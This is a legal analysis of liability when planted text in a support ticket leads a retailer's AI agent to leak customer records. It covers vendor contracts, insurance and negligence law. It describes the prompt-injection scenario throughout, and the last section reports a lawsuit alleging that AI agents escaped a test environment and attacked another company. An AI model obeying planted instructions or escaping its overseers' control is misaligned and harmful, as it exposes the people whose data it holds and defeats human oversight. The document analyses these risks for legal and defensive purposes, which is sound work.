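Model providers promise little about what the model will do. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic must take reasonable care of the customer's confidential information, but it supplies the service "as is" and leaves the customer to decide when a person should review the output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, deal with agents directly, making the customer responsible for the actions OpenAI's "dots and related agentic features" take, for the content they share, and for appropriate oversight.

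That clause may not cover an agent that the retailer builds itself through OpenAI's programming interface, but the general agreement has much the same effect. Its May 2025 version, which a newer one replaced on 1 January 2026, made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including activity by people using the customer's own application.

Two other kinds of clause then determine how much each party pays. A liability cap limits the total one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses, usually the cost of defending and settling claims by outsiders.

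| Standard terms | Cap on the supplier's liability | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover | Does the cap limit that duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, June 2026 | 12 months' fees for the services concerned | Claims arising from the customer's data or its misuse of the service | Apparently yes |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Claims related to the customer's content or applications | No |
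| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | Claims related to the customer's inputs or other data | No |

Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications*, which adapt its standard contract to particular countries, also set the cap at 12 months' fees in the version for Mexico.

The suppliers' indemnities are much narrower. Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic each agree to defend customers against claims that the product infringes intellectual property, and Google Cloud describes its indemnity for generative AI in the same way. These indemnities would help a retailer whose agent copied a photograph, but they would not cover a leak of 40,000 addresses.

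*Agentic AI* (February 2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, traces this gap to contracts written for passive software under human control. An agent takes actions that can harm people outside the contract, for example by using their personal data illegally. Standard indemnities seldom cover an agent's acts or omissions, so the company that deployed it has no clear way to pass on the cost of the resulting claims.

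A retailer that rents a model directly may owe its provider more than the provider could owe the retailer. If shoppers sued Anthropic over a leak, the claim would arguably relate to data the retailer had supplied, so the retailer might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, with no upper limit. It would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's breach of contract or violation of the law. The retailer's claim against Anthropic would be capped at a year's fees.

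Notice terms can also cost the retailer money. Salesforce and Anthropic both require customers to report a compromise promptly, and a party that wants an indemnity must promptly report the claim. Under Anthropic's terms, a late report cancels the indemnity only if the delay materially harms the defence. Rules on when the supplier must tell the customer about a breach are usually in a separate data processing addendum, which Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI (2025) each make part of the contract. The retailer should keep each supplier's notice addresses and deadlines in its incident plan so that staff don't have to search several contracts on the day of a leak.

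### Vendor's failure, customer's configuration or outsider's act

When planted text causes a large leak, the model, the agent's permissions and the outbound controls have usually all failed, so each company in the chain can point to a failure that was another company's responsibility.

The attacker is the most to blame but will rarely be found or able to pay. The vendor is still bound by its contract, because a promise to prevent unauthorised access is largely a promise to keep outsiders out. Salesforce makes an exception for events beyond its reasonable control, such as an attack that floods its servers, but the exception covers only its promise to keep the service running.

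A vendor's best defence is that the customer configured the agent badly. Google Cloud's guide says customers are "responsible for the secure configuration and operation of your agent platform". It describes protection against prompt injection as a shared responsibility, in which Google supplies controls and the customer designs a secure application. The customer has to switch on some of those controls, including Model Armor, which filters injections and sensitive data, and the logs that record each time an agent reads or writes data. A retailer that had left both off would struggle to show that it had configured the agent properly, and would lack the records to prove that something else had caused the leak.

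A contract can oblige a customer to follow the vendor's guidance. Salesforce requires customers to use its services in accordance with its documentation, and a customer that doesn't may have to indemnify Salesforce against third-party claims. In the PipeLeak case described earlier, Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific", and a retailer should expect to hear the same argument.

The vendor's position is weakest when its own software fails, as in the SalesBleed case, where the fault lay in software meant to remove untrusted links. Even then, the contract's wording supports arguments on both sides. Salesforce could argue that the agent was acting for the customer, so the disclosure was "by Customer" and the promise of safeguards did not cover it. The retailer could reply that it never chose to disclose anything, and that the contract defines a user as an individual, which an agent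 is not.

Salesforce's ban on storing "Malicious Code" could also hurt the retailer. Salesforce defines the term as code, files, scripts, agents or programs intended to do harm, so a ticket attachment containing a planted instruction might qualify, even though an outsider sent it. The argument is weak for ordinary words in a message, but the retailer could still ask Salesforce to confirm that the ban does not apply to material from outsiders.

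The loss is hardest to divide when the retailer followed all the vendor's advice and the model still acted on the planted text. Neither side has clearly broken a promise, so the loss stays with the retailer. Clifford Chance warns that a vendor's customers may bear the whole liability even when they have configured an agent correctly, which it finds contradictory because the vendor largely controls how the agent behaves. That criticism is fair when a model picks the wrong supplier to pay, but it applies less well to database agents, because the permissions the retailer grants determine how many records an injection can expose.

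### An invented loss of £1.35 million

Suppose the retailer is British and gives its agent broad access to the customer table, and a planted instruction causes the agent to leak 40,000 of the 200,000 records. The retailer spends £150,000 investigating the leak and £200,000 responding to it, including writing to customers and answering their calls. Customers' claims cost another £1 million. The total is £1.35 million, or £33.75 per leaked record.

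The retailer pays its vendor £120,000 a year. If the vendor is liable and its cap is one year's fees, the retailer recovers at most:

£120,000 ÷ £1,350,000 ≈ 9%

With a cap of five years' fees, the figure rises to 44% (£600,000 ÷ £1,350,000). Other wording in the contract can reduce both.

| Terms | Most the vendor pays | Share of the loss | Left with the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fees, for a £30,000 agent product only | £30,000 | 2% | £1,320,000 |
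| One year's fees for everything | £120,000 | 9% | £1,230,000 |
| Five years' fees, with customers' claims excluded | £350,000 | 26% | £1,000,000 |
| Five years' fees, with nothing excluded | £600,000 | 44% | £750,000 |

The £30,000 row is included because Salesforce's cap counts only the fees for the services that gave rise to the liability. If the retailer pays £30,000 for the agent and the rest of its bill is for other products, the vendor may argue that only the £30,000 counts.

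The third row reflects a common exclusion. Salesforce and Anthropic both exclude lost profits and "consequential" loss, roughly meaning loss that follows only indirectly from a breach. The terms don't specify whether consequential loss includes the cost of settling customers' claims. Clifford Chance expects many of the losses that agents cause, including regulatory fines and lost customers, to be excluded.

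OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was more generous on this point, letting the customer claim indirect losses too if OpenAI broke its security commitments. But the cap of 12 months' fees still applied, so a customer with losses like the retailer's would not have recovered any more money.

All these figures are maximums. If the retailer had an even chance of proving a breach, a £120,000 cap would be worth £60,000 on average, and legal costs could easily exceed that.

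Caps based on fees work especially badly when a model provider charges by use. If the retailer built its own agent and paid the provider £6,000 in the year before the leak, the provider's cap would cover 0.4% of the loss. The cap would be even lower for a new agent, because the retailer would have paid for only a few months.

Customers get even less protection for features still in testing. For a preview feature, Google Cloud pays no more than $25,000, or the ordinary cap if that is lower, and offers no indemnity. It also tells customers not to use such features for personal data. OpenAI also excludes its beta services from any indemnity. Vendors often release new agent functions as previews, so the retailer should check a feature's status before connecting it to customer records.

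If a customer buys through a reseller, Google Cloud calculates its liability cap from the fees the customer paid the reseller, and does not pay damages that the customer has already claimed from the reseller for the same event. If the data are held under the reseller's account, Google's data processing terms with the retailer don't apply to them.

The vendor has a similar problem with its model provider. If one weakness in a model exposes 50 of the vendor's customers, each with a cap of £120,000, the vendor could owe them £6 million. If it paid the provider £2 million over the previous year, terms like Anthropic's would limit its recovery to that amount, a third of what it owed, even if the model caused the entire loss. This gives the vendor a strong reason to resist higher caps for its own customers.

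The retailer can reduce its loss far more by narrowing the agent's permissions. If the agent could read only a work queue of 40 customers, and response costs and claims fell in proportion, they would come to £1,200 instead of £1.2 million. The investigation might still cost £150,000, but one year's fees would cover 79% of the £151,200 total.

### Clauses to ask for and the vendor's objections

Clifford Chance recommends that buyers of high-value or bespoke agents ask for AI-specific promises, wider indemnities, higher liability caps and rights to see how the agent reached its decisions. The retailer might adapt these requests as follows.

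| Clause | The vendor's case against it |
|---|---|
| Named controls against injection, such as an enforced allowlist, with a deadline for fixing flaws | Attacks change, and a fixed list of controls soon goes out of date |
| A leak through planted text counts as unauthorised access if the retailer followed the vendor's configuration guide | The customer chooses the data, tools and permissions, and no vendor can stop every injection |
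| Response costs, investigation costs and customers' claims count as direct losses | The customer decides how much to spend |
| A separate, higher cap for data breaches | One flaw can affect every customer in the same week |
| An indemnity for claims by people whose data leaked | The vendor has no say in what data the retailer collects |
| A cap on the retailer's own indemnity to the vendor | The vendor can't check what customers put into the service |
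| Notice of a breach within 48 hours, with the relevant logs | Early findings are often wrong, and logs may reveal other customers' data |
| Notice before a new tool or connection goes live | The vendor can't hold back updates until thousands of customers have reviewed them |

A serious objection to a higher cap is that a single flaw could affect every customer at once. If 1,000 customers each pay £120,000 a year, the vendor earns £120 million a year from them. With caps of five years' fees, such a flaw could cost it £600 million. The vendor would have to charge more or risk being unable to pay anyone. One compromise is to apply the higher cap only when the vendor's own software fails. That would have covered the fault in Salesforce's link redaction, but not a database account to which the retailer had given too much access.

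The vendor is also right that it can't stop every injection, as David C argued, so the retailer should prefer a promise of named controls to a promise that injections will never succeed. The vendor can keep the first promise, and the retailer can prove a breach if the vendor doesn't.

The objections about spending and logs are easier to address. The contract can limit recovery to reasonable costs and let the vendor approve the investigators in advance. It can also let the vendor remove other customers' data from the logs before sharing them.

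A retailer that pays £120,000 a year probably won't get all eight clauses. Clifford Chance doubts that buyers of off-the-shelf tools can negotiate much, although it expects suppliers' terms to improve as they did for earlier online software. The retailer should start with the breach cap and the list of direct losses, because each is worth much less without the other. In the invented case, with a five-year cap, the retailer recovers £600,000 if it has the list but might recover only £350,000 if it doesn't. It should then ask for prompt notice and logs, which cost the vendor little and which it needs to answer its own customers.

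The retailer also has to put the agreed wording in the right document. Salesforce gives its order form priority over the main agreement but treats any terms in the customer's own purchase order as void. OpenAI's service terms override the customer's agreement in a conflict, so a negotiated clause should state that it prevails. Anthropic can update its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, so the retailer has reason to save a dated copy of the terms that applied when the agent went live.

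### Legal limits on exclusions

The law prevents a company from excluding some kinds of liability, but these limits seldom help when two businesses dispute who pays for a data leak. Google Cloud's terms for preview features list typical exceptions to a liability cap, including fraud, death or injury caused by negligence, and anything else the law does not allow a contract to limit. The theft of customer addresses doesn't normally fall under the first two.

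Under English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally requires a business that uses its own standard terms to limit its liability to another business to show that the limit was reasonable. If the limit is a sum of money, a court considers the resources the supplier could expect to have and how far it could have insured itself. A retailer could argue that a large vendor could have insured itself for more than £120,000. The vendor would reply that the retailer could have bought its own insurance, chosen another product, or paid for a higher limit. Courts are usually reluctant to release an experienced company from terms it understood when it signed.

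That test may not apply to the retailer's contracts, because it generally covers only contracts governed by the law of a part of the UK. Under Anthropic's standard terms for British customers, Irish law governs the contract and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin. The retailer's lawyers should check which law governs each contract before relying on any UK protection.

Even where the law protects business customers, the remedy may be small. Some Australian customers have statutory guarantees that a contract can't remove. Google Cloud's terms for Australia limit its liability under those guarantees, as far as the law permits, to supplying the service again or paying for someone else to supply it, neither of which would cover the cost of a business sending 40,000 letters to its own customers.

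Gross negligence may also lift a liability cap. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement removed the cap for it, but Salesforce's and Anthropic's terms contain no such exception. The retailer would need to show much more than that the vendor missed a flaw, for example that it knew customers' data were leaking and did nothing for months.

### Whether cyber insurance pays

Contracts return so little that insurance is a more promising source of money after a large leak. In IT Brew's article, Sanders advises companies that adopt agents to ask their lawyers about data-leak insurance. Cyber policies commonly pay for investigation, response, and claims by people whose data leaked. Whether a policy covers a leak through an AI agent depends on its wording.

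The most important term in the policy is the event that triggers payment. If the policy pays only after "unauthorised access" to a computer system, the insurer could argue that nobody broke in, because the agent used a valid account and ran queries that its permissions allowed. The retailer is better off with a policy that covers any unauthorised disclosure of personal data and also pays when an employee or an agent discloses records by mistake.

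Exclusions can then remove this cover. Some insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to business policies. An exclusion for any loss arising from the use of AI could leave the retailer uninsured for a leak through its agent, even if its policy would cover the same leak through its website. Many policies also exclude liabilities that a company has taken on by contract, which might include the retailer's uncapped indemnity to its model provider. If the retailer told the insurer that its agent could read only one customer's record at a time, but the agent could read all 200,000, the insurer may pay less or nothing.

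The retailer should describe the agent to its insurer before launch and ask for a written answer on whether its policy would cover a leak in which a customer's ticket causes the agent to send other customers' details to an outsider. It should also ask how soon it must report an incident and whether it needs approval before hiring investigators, because a policy may not cover costs that the insurer did not approve.

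Suppose the policy covers the invented leak up to a limit of £1 million, and the retailer bears the first £50,000. The insurer pays £1 million of the £1.35 million, leaving £350,000. If the vendor pays its full £120,000 and all of that goes to the retailer, the retailer bears £230,000. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue the vendor in the retailer's place, but it faces the same cap, so it may ask to see the vendor's contract before setting the premium. If an AI exclusion applies, the insurer pays nothing and the retailer bears at least £1.23 million.

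## Suing in negligence after customer records are disclosed

The retailer's hypothetical loss of £1.35 million included £1 million for customers' claims, on the assumption that the customers had a right to compensation. Negligence, the general law on carelessness, is one possible source of that right. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by taking too little care, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

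Suppose Ms Reid is one of the 40,000 customers whose records leaked. The agent sent her name, address and recent orders to the outsider who planted the text. A week later, a caller quoted details of her sofa order and tricked her into paying £600 to release it from a warehouse. She also worries about who has her address. Her negligence claim would probably fail in England even if the retailer had been careless, but an American court would be more likely to let it proceed.

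### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce covers

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how existing English law applies when AI causes harm that its developers and users did not intend. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, which published it on 7 July 2026. It does not bind any court. Whittaker, who advised the drafters, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it also leaves out data protection law. It therefore covers only part of Ms Reid's position.

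According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why negligence can't apply to AI failures, but says nobody appears to have applied it to one yet. Ms Reid's lawyers would have to argue from older cases about other kinds of harm.

According to the Taskforce, customers can't hold the retailer vicariously liable for an AI agent as if the agent were an employee. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if it was not careless itself. An agent is not a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong for which the retailer could be vicariously liable. The retailer would still be liable for a careless human employee, such as the programmer who connected the agent through an account that could read the whole customer table.

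Some organisations also owe duties they cannot pass to anyone else. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust that uses a faulty diagnostic tool can't escape liability to a patient by blaming the tool's developer. A shop that stores an address has taken on much less responsibility than a hospital treating a patient, so Ms Reid is unlikely to succeed on this basis.

### Duty after Warren v DSG Retail

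The main obstacle for Ms Reid is a 2021 High Court decision about another retailer, DSG, which traded as Dixons Carphone. Attackers broke into DSG's systems, installed malicious software on thousands of its tills and potentially had access to data on about 14 million people. Darren Warren, a customer, sought up to £5,000 because his name, address, date of birth and contact details might have been among the data, according to *Warren v DSG Retail Ltd*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court.

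Mr Justice Saini dismissed the negligence claim. Data protection law already required DSG to keep the data secure, so he saw no need or justification for a second duty in negligence. He relied on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Smeaton v Equifax*, as Deka Chambers' *The proper scope of the tort of misuse of private information* (2021) explains. According to the law firm Wiggin, he also held that being DSG's customer did not create a close enough relationship for a duty of care.

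It probably wouldn't help Ms Reid that Parliament has since replaced the 1998 Act applied in *Warren*, because the newer law also imposes security duties and provides for compensation. She has a better argument about how her data left. Warren had also claimed for misuse of private information, which Saini held requires a positive action by the defendant. He compared DSG to a householder who leaves a window unlocked. If a burglar takes private papers, it would be artificial to say that the householder had published them.

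The retailer's agent did more than fail to secure Ms Reid's address. It queried the customer table and put the address into an outgoing message, much as a shop assistant might read it out to a caller with a convincing story. The retailer would reply that it never chose to use her data that way and that an outsider's text had directed the agent. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

This argument could revive a claim for misuse of private information, but it does little to support a negligence claim. Saini objected to a duty of care because a statute already covered the subject, and that remains true whether the retailer acted or failed to act. Ms Reid can still sue under the statute. 11KBW's *DSG v Information Commissioner* reports that the Court of Appeal interpreted the statute's security duty broadly in February 2026.

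### Reasonable care when injection can't be fully prevented

If a higher court recognised a duty, Ms Reid would have to show that the retailer took less care than a reasonable company in its position. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, courts will probably consider industry guidance, expert evidence, the choice of model and how the defendant tested it. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds that courts may ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

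The NCSC's warning that prompt injection may never be fully preventable helps both sides. The retailer can argue that one successful injection is weak evidence of carelessness, because nobody can prevent them all. Ms Reid can argue that a company that expects some injections to succeed should limit the damage they can do, as the same guidance advises.

Her argument is stronger if she directs it at the database permissions, because the retailer could have prevented the agent from reading 40,000 people's records, even though nobody could have guaranteed that the model would ignore the planted text. If the retailer had used the per-customer view, tested the agent and had staff check each draft, and one customer's address still leaked, it would probably have taken reasonable care. That customer would then recover nothing in negligence. Without fault, in the Taskforce's words, "the risk of harm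 lies where it falls", subject to a few exceptions such as defective physical products.

Mandagere notes that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it hard to predict how the system would fail. A court would more likely ask whether the retailer could have foreseen that some ticket might redirect the agent, even though it could not have predicted the wording. Researchers had publicly described that risk since 2022. The date of the leak also matters, because a court judges care by what people knew at the time. A retailer that gave an agent broad access in early 2023 would have a better excuse than one that did so after the NCSC published its advice in December 2025.

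### Proving what caused the leak

Ms Reid must then show that she would not have suffered the loss but for the retailer's carelessness. This is easy if she complains about permissions, since the per-customer view could not have returned her record in response to someone else's ticket. It is harder if she complains that the retailer had no input filter, because a filter might have missed the text.

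The Taskforce suggests that experts could fill such gaps by experiment, such as by comparing simulations with different inputs or guardrails. If the retailer had saved the full prompt, an expert could rerun the session 100 times without a filter and 100 times with one. If the leak occurred in 90 of the runs without a filter and 20 of the runs with one, Ms Reid could argue that a filter would probably have protected her, which is the standard of proof in a civil claim.

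If the retailer kept no logs, a court may judge Ms Reid's evidence generously and the retailer's critically. The Court of Appeal took this approach in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), in which a shipping company had failed to measure the noise its crew worked in. The principle applies when the defendant's breach made the facts hard to prove, so it would help Ms Reid most if reasonable care required the retailer to keep the missing logs.

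A leak through an agent usually follows several failures at once. If avoiding any one of them would have prevented the leak, each passes the "but for" test, and Ms Reid needs to prove carelessness in only one.

The "but for" test works less well if the records left by two routes at the same time, such as an e-mail and a web link, because closing only one would not have stopped the leak. English law sometimes accepts proof that a breach materially contributed to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement extends this approach to AI in principle. Courts have also allowed some claimants to prove only that a breach increased the risk of harm, but so far just in personal injury cases, such as those about asbestos.

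Ms Reid also has to show that this leak led to her £600 loss. Her name and address could have come from an earlier breach at another company, but the caller knew about her sofa order, which makes the retailer a much more likely source.

### Whether an outsider misused the agent or it acted autonomously

Even if the retailer's carelessness was one cause of the harm, the outsider's deliberate act may break the legal chain between that carelessness and the harm. The Taskforce considers a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, but "highly likely" to be liable when the AI causes harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places both conclusions within the statement's discussion of causation, so a claimant must still prove duty and breach.

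An agent that obeys a planted instruction has features of both situations. The retailer would call it misuse, because a criminal wrote the text to steal data and the agent would otherwise have answered an ordinary ticket. The Taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows criminals may misuse its products but is not generally liable when they do.

Ms Reid would say that the agent acted autonomously. The outsider never logged in or ran a query. The model chose the tool call, and the retailer's software carried it out using the retailer's own account. The agent differs from a knife because it can choose what to do, and because the retailer was still running it when the records leaked, whereas a knife's manufacturer no longer has the knife when the crime takes place. She could also use the Taskforce's comparison between an autonomous AI and a child, whose deliberate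 acts usually don't break the chain of causation. A shopkeeper who leaves a child in charge of the till should expect that a stranger might talk the child into opening it.

The retailer would have a weak argument that data theft by injection was unforeseeable. Public reports contain no confirmed case of an agent disclosing customer records this way, but researchers had demonstrated such attacks on Supabase and Salesforce products, and a risk can be foreseeable before anyone has suffered a loss from it. Much would also depend on the agent's capabilities, how independently it worked and how closely staff supervised it, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). An agent that sent its own e-mail would look more autonomous than one whose drafts an employee had to approve.

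Injection is probably closer to misuse, because the harmful purpose comes entirely from the outsider. But the retailer may still be liable, because the Taskforce makes an exception when the defendant had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it but didn't. The retailer had that power because it set the agent's permissions. Whichever category a court chose, it would ask whether the retailer should have limited the agent's access.

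The choice of category matters more to the model provider, which can't change the retailer's database permissions. The Taskforce says that under the misuse rule, the circumstances would have to be more extreme the more general the AI's purpose, and a language model has a very general purpose.

### Distress and money lost without injury

Warren's negligence claim also failed because he had suffered no damage the law recognised. Anxiety is not enough unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. Ms Reid's worry about her address would therefore not support a claim in negligence.

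Ms Reid's £600 is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property. English negligence law usually doesn't compensate it, partly because one careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money. The main exception applies when the defendant has assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant from that kind of loss, as a bank may do when it vouches for a customer's finances. She could argue that the retailer did this by promising in its privacy notice to keep her details safe. After *Warren*, a court would probably want more than an ordinary customer relationship, and she might do better to sue in contract for breach of that promise.

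If a customer had moved to escape a violent former partner, and that person found and injured them after the leak, negligence law would recognise the injury as damage. The defendant could still argue that the data protection statute leaves no room for a duty of care, although a court might be less willing to accept that argument when the injury is physical.

Small sums also discourage individual claims. The hypothetical £1 million is £25 for each of the 40,000 customers. After *Warren*, 4 Pump Court expected many customers to be left with a small statutory claim, which may go to a court track where the winner can't recover legal costs. The ruling also made it harder to recover the premium for insurance against losing, which can exceed the compensation in dispute.

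### Duty and financial loss in the United States

If the leak also affects the retailer's American customers, their negligence claims fall mainly under state law, so the answer depends on which state's law applies. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals had stolen employees' data from a medical centre's computers. Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on an internet-connected system must take reasonable care to protect it. The theft didn't excuse the employer, because poor security made such a crime foreseeable.

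American claimants may also find it easier to treat the agent like an employee. The law is not settled, but *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents acting for their users. If they did, Ms Reid's American counterpart could argue that the retailer is responsible for its agent's carelessness, though a court would still have to decide what carelessness means for software.

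The American economic loss rule resembles the English restriction on pure economic loss. In many states it bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially those that a contract could have covered. Pennsylvania's court decided that the rule didn't bar the *Dittman* claims because the duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. Other states apply the rule more strictly, so whether a customer who lost £600 has a claim may depend on the state.

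### Standing after TransUnion v. Ramirez

A customer who sues in a federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the inaccurate reports. The risk that the agency would later send reports about the other 6,332 was not enough.

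The 40,000 customers whose records leaked resemble the 1,853 in that an outsider received their data. But courts disagree over whether theft alone is a concrete injury or whether a customer needs evidence that someone has misused the data. Ms Reid, who lost £600, would be in a much stronger position than a customer who had only received a warning letter.

A 2023 breach at Sav-Rx, which manages prescription benefits, exposed the information of more than 2.8 million people. In January 2026, a federal judge in Nebraska allowed one claimant's negligence claim to continue but held that the other claimants lacked standing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sav-Rx Stuck With One Claim in Class Suit Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026), the ruling illustrates how much weight federal courts give to allegations that data was actually misused. State courts set their own rules on standing, so a customer who lacks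 standing in federal court may still be able to sue in state court.

The litigation over Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, is closer to the retailer's situation. Criminals took data belonging to at least 165 organisations from its platform, including 560 million customer records from Ticketmaster. In October 2025, a federal court in Montana ruled that consumers had shown standing to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025).

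The consumers say Snowflake's clients could have prevented the theft by using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This resembles a claim that a retailer should have switched on a vendor's security setting. *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025) reports that the court is requiring Snowflake and its clients Ticketmaster and LendingTree to continue defending negligence and other claims.

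These rulings allow the claims to continue but do not find that anyone was careless. At this stage, American courts generally assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Many cases then settle before a court decides what reasonable care required. In December 2025, the US District Court for the District of Montana permanently dismissed the Advance Auto Parts claimants' claims against Snowflake at both sides' request (*In re Snowflake*, 2025).

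### Comparing the cost of care with the expected loss

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the retailer could redesign its database permissions for £30,000, and the existing design has a 5% yearly chance of causing the £1.35 million loss. The expected loss is:

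0.05 × £1,350,000 = £67,500

The redesign costs less than half of that, so the formula suggests that the retailer was careless not to carry it out. Changing some of the assumptions, but not all of them, would reverse this result.

| Assumption | Expected loss avoided in one year | Cost in one year | Redesign justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The redesign prevents the whole loss | £67,500 | £30,000 | Yes |
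| The retailer still spends £150,000 on an investigation | £60,000 | £30,000 | Yes |
| Only customers' claims count as harm | £50,000 | £30,000 | Yes |
| Staff also need £40,000 a year to answer tickets the agent no longer can | £67,500 | £70,000 | No |
| The yearly chance of a leak is 1% | £13,500 | £30,000 | No |

The third row is there because Hand weighed injury to other people, but much of the £1.35 million is the retailer's own expense. The last two results depend on counting only one year. If the redesign lasts three years, it costs £150,000 including the extra staff, against an expected loss of £202,500. With a 1% yearly chance, the three-year expected loss is £40,500, which still exceeds £30,000. A retailer that rejected the redesign on a one-year calculation would therefore have a poor defence.

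The probability is the hardest figure to defend. A 5% yearly chance would be about right if the retailer expected five serious attempts a year and each had a 1% chance of success (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%). Tests can estimate the success rate, but nobody has good data on the number of attempts. The £30,000 cost of the redesign equals the expected yearly loss, given a £1.35 million leak, at a yearly probability of about 2.2%. The experts could therefore disagree widely and still reach the same conclusion, provided their estimates were all on the same side of 2.2%.

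The formula also shows when further precautions stop being worthwhile. Once the per-customer view is in place, a leak of one record might cost little more than the £150,000 investigation. With a 5% chance of a leak each year, the remaining expected loss is about £7,500 a year, which would not justify spending another £30,000 a year on a better filter. Injection can't be fully prevented, so it is sensible that the law requires precautions only up to a reasonable cost.

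Courts rarely do this calculation. English judges also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of preventing it, but without a fixed formula, and American juries usually hear only that the defendant had to act reasonably. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although few of their competitors did. Ma and colleagues' survey of database servers suggests that many companies may copy setup instructions that give an agent too much access, but a retailer could not rely on that practice to excuse its own.

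### When the vendor or model provider owes a duty

Ms Reid has no contract with the retailer's suppliers, but she could sue them in negligence if they owed her a duty of care. The Taskforce thinks that, in England, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is more likely to be liable than the developer of a general-purpose model. In its example, the maker of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. A vendor that sells a support agent with a faulty link filter is in a similar position, because the retailer can't easily discover the fault.

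The Taskforce also suggests that a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has previously issued updates to address risks. Salesforce's repairs to Agentforce are updates of that kind. A&O Shearman points out that this could discourage vendors from fixing flaws, but thinks the risk of leaving customers exposed and facing more claims will probably outweigh that disincentive.

A claimant would find it harder to establish that the model provider owed a duty of care. The Taskforce considers a duty unlikely where someone puts a general-purpose model to an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. Connecting a model to a customer database is foreseeable, since providers advertise their models for agents, but providers can't control whether a particular retailer tests its agent properly.

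A provider could also be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm its misuse could cause. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives because misuse of an AI model can cause much more serious and widespread harm. It still expects English courts to find a duty of care only very rarely, because they are reluctant to recognise one towards an unlimited group of people.

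*Raine v OpenAI*, a pending Californian case that Mandagere discusses, tests a model developer's duty more directly. The claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide and that OpenAI should have protected vulnerable users. OpenAI says ChatGPT advised the user more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. A ruling for the claimants might not help Ms Reid, because courts recognise duties to prevent death and injury much more readily than duties to prevent financial loss.

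If the retailer had to compensate Ms Reid, it could ask an English court to make the vendor pay a share under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court could do so only if the vendor was also liable to her for the same damage, and the vendor's contract with the retailer may expressly limit what it pays. If the retailer sued the vendor for its own losses, a court could reduce the retailer's damages for contributory negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives the Taskforce's examples of this, which include a user who ignores the supplier's warnings or fails to intervene when errors first appear.

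American courts have been more willing to let customers sue a vendor directly. In October 2024, a federal court in California held that claimants had plausibly alleged that Accellion, a cloud company whose file-transfer product other organisations used, owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024). In July 2025, a judge let negligence claims continue against Progress Software, which makes the file-transfer product MOVEit, according to MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025). Hagens Berman, a law firm acting for the claimants, reports in *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025) that the court also found it plausible that organisations using MOVEit had failed to take reasonable measures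 to protect people's data.

These companies sold products that stored or moved personal data, so the cases are a better guide to a platform vendor's duty than to a model provider's. An essay in Noema argues that American developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. A developer that did the usual training and testing would probably escape liability when someone bypassed its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. For injection, the deployer and the vendor control most of the well-established precautions, since they decide what data the model can reach.

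### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models left OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

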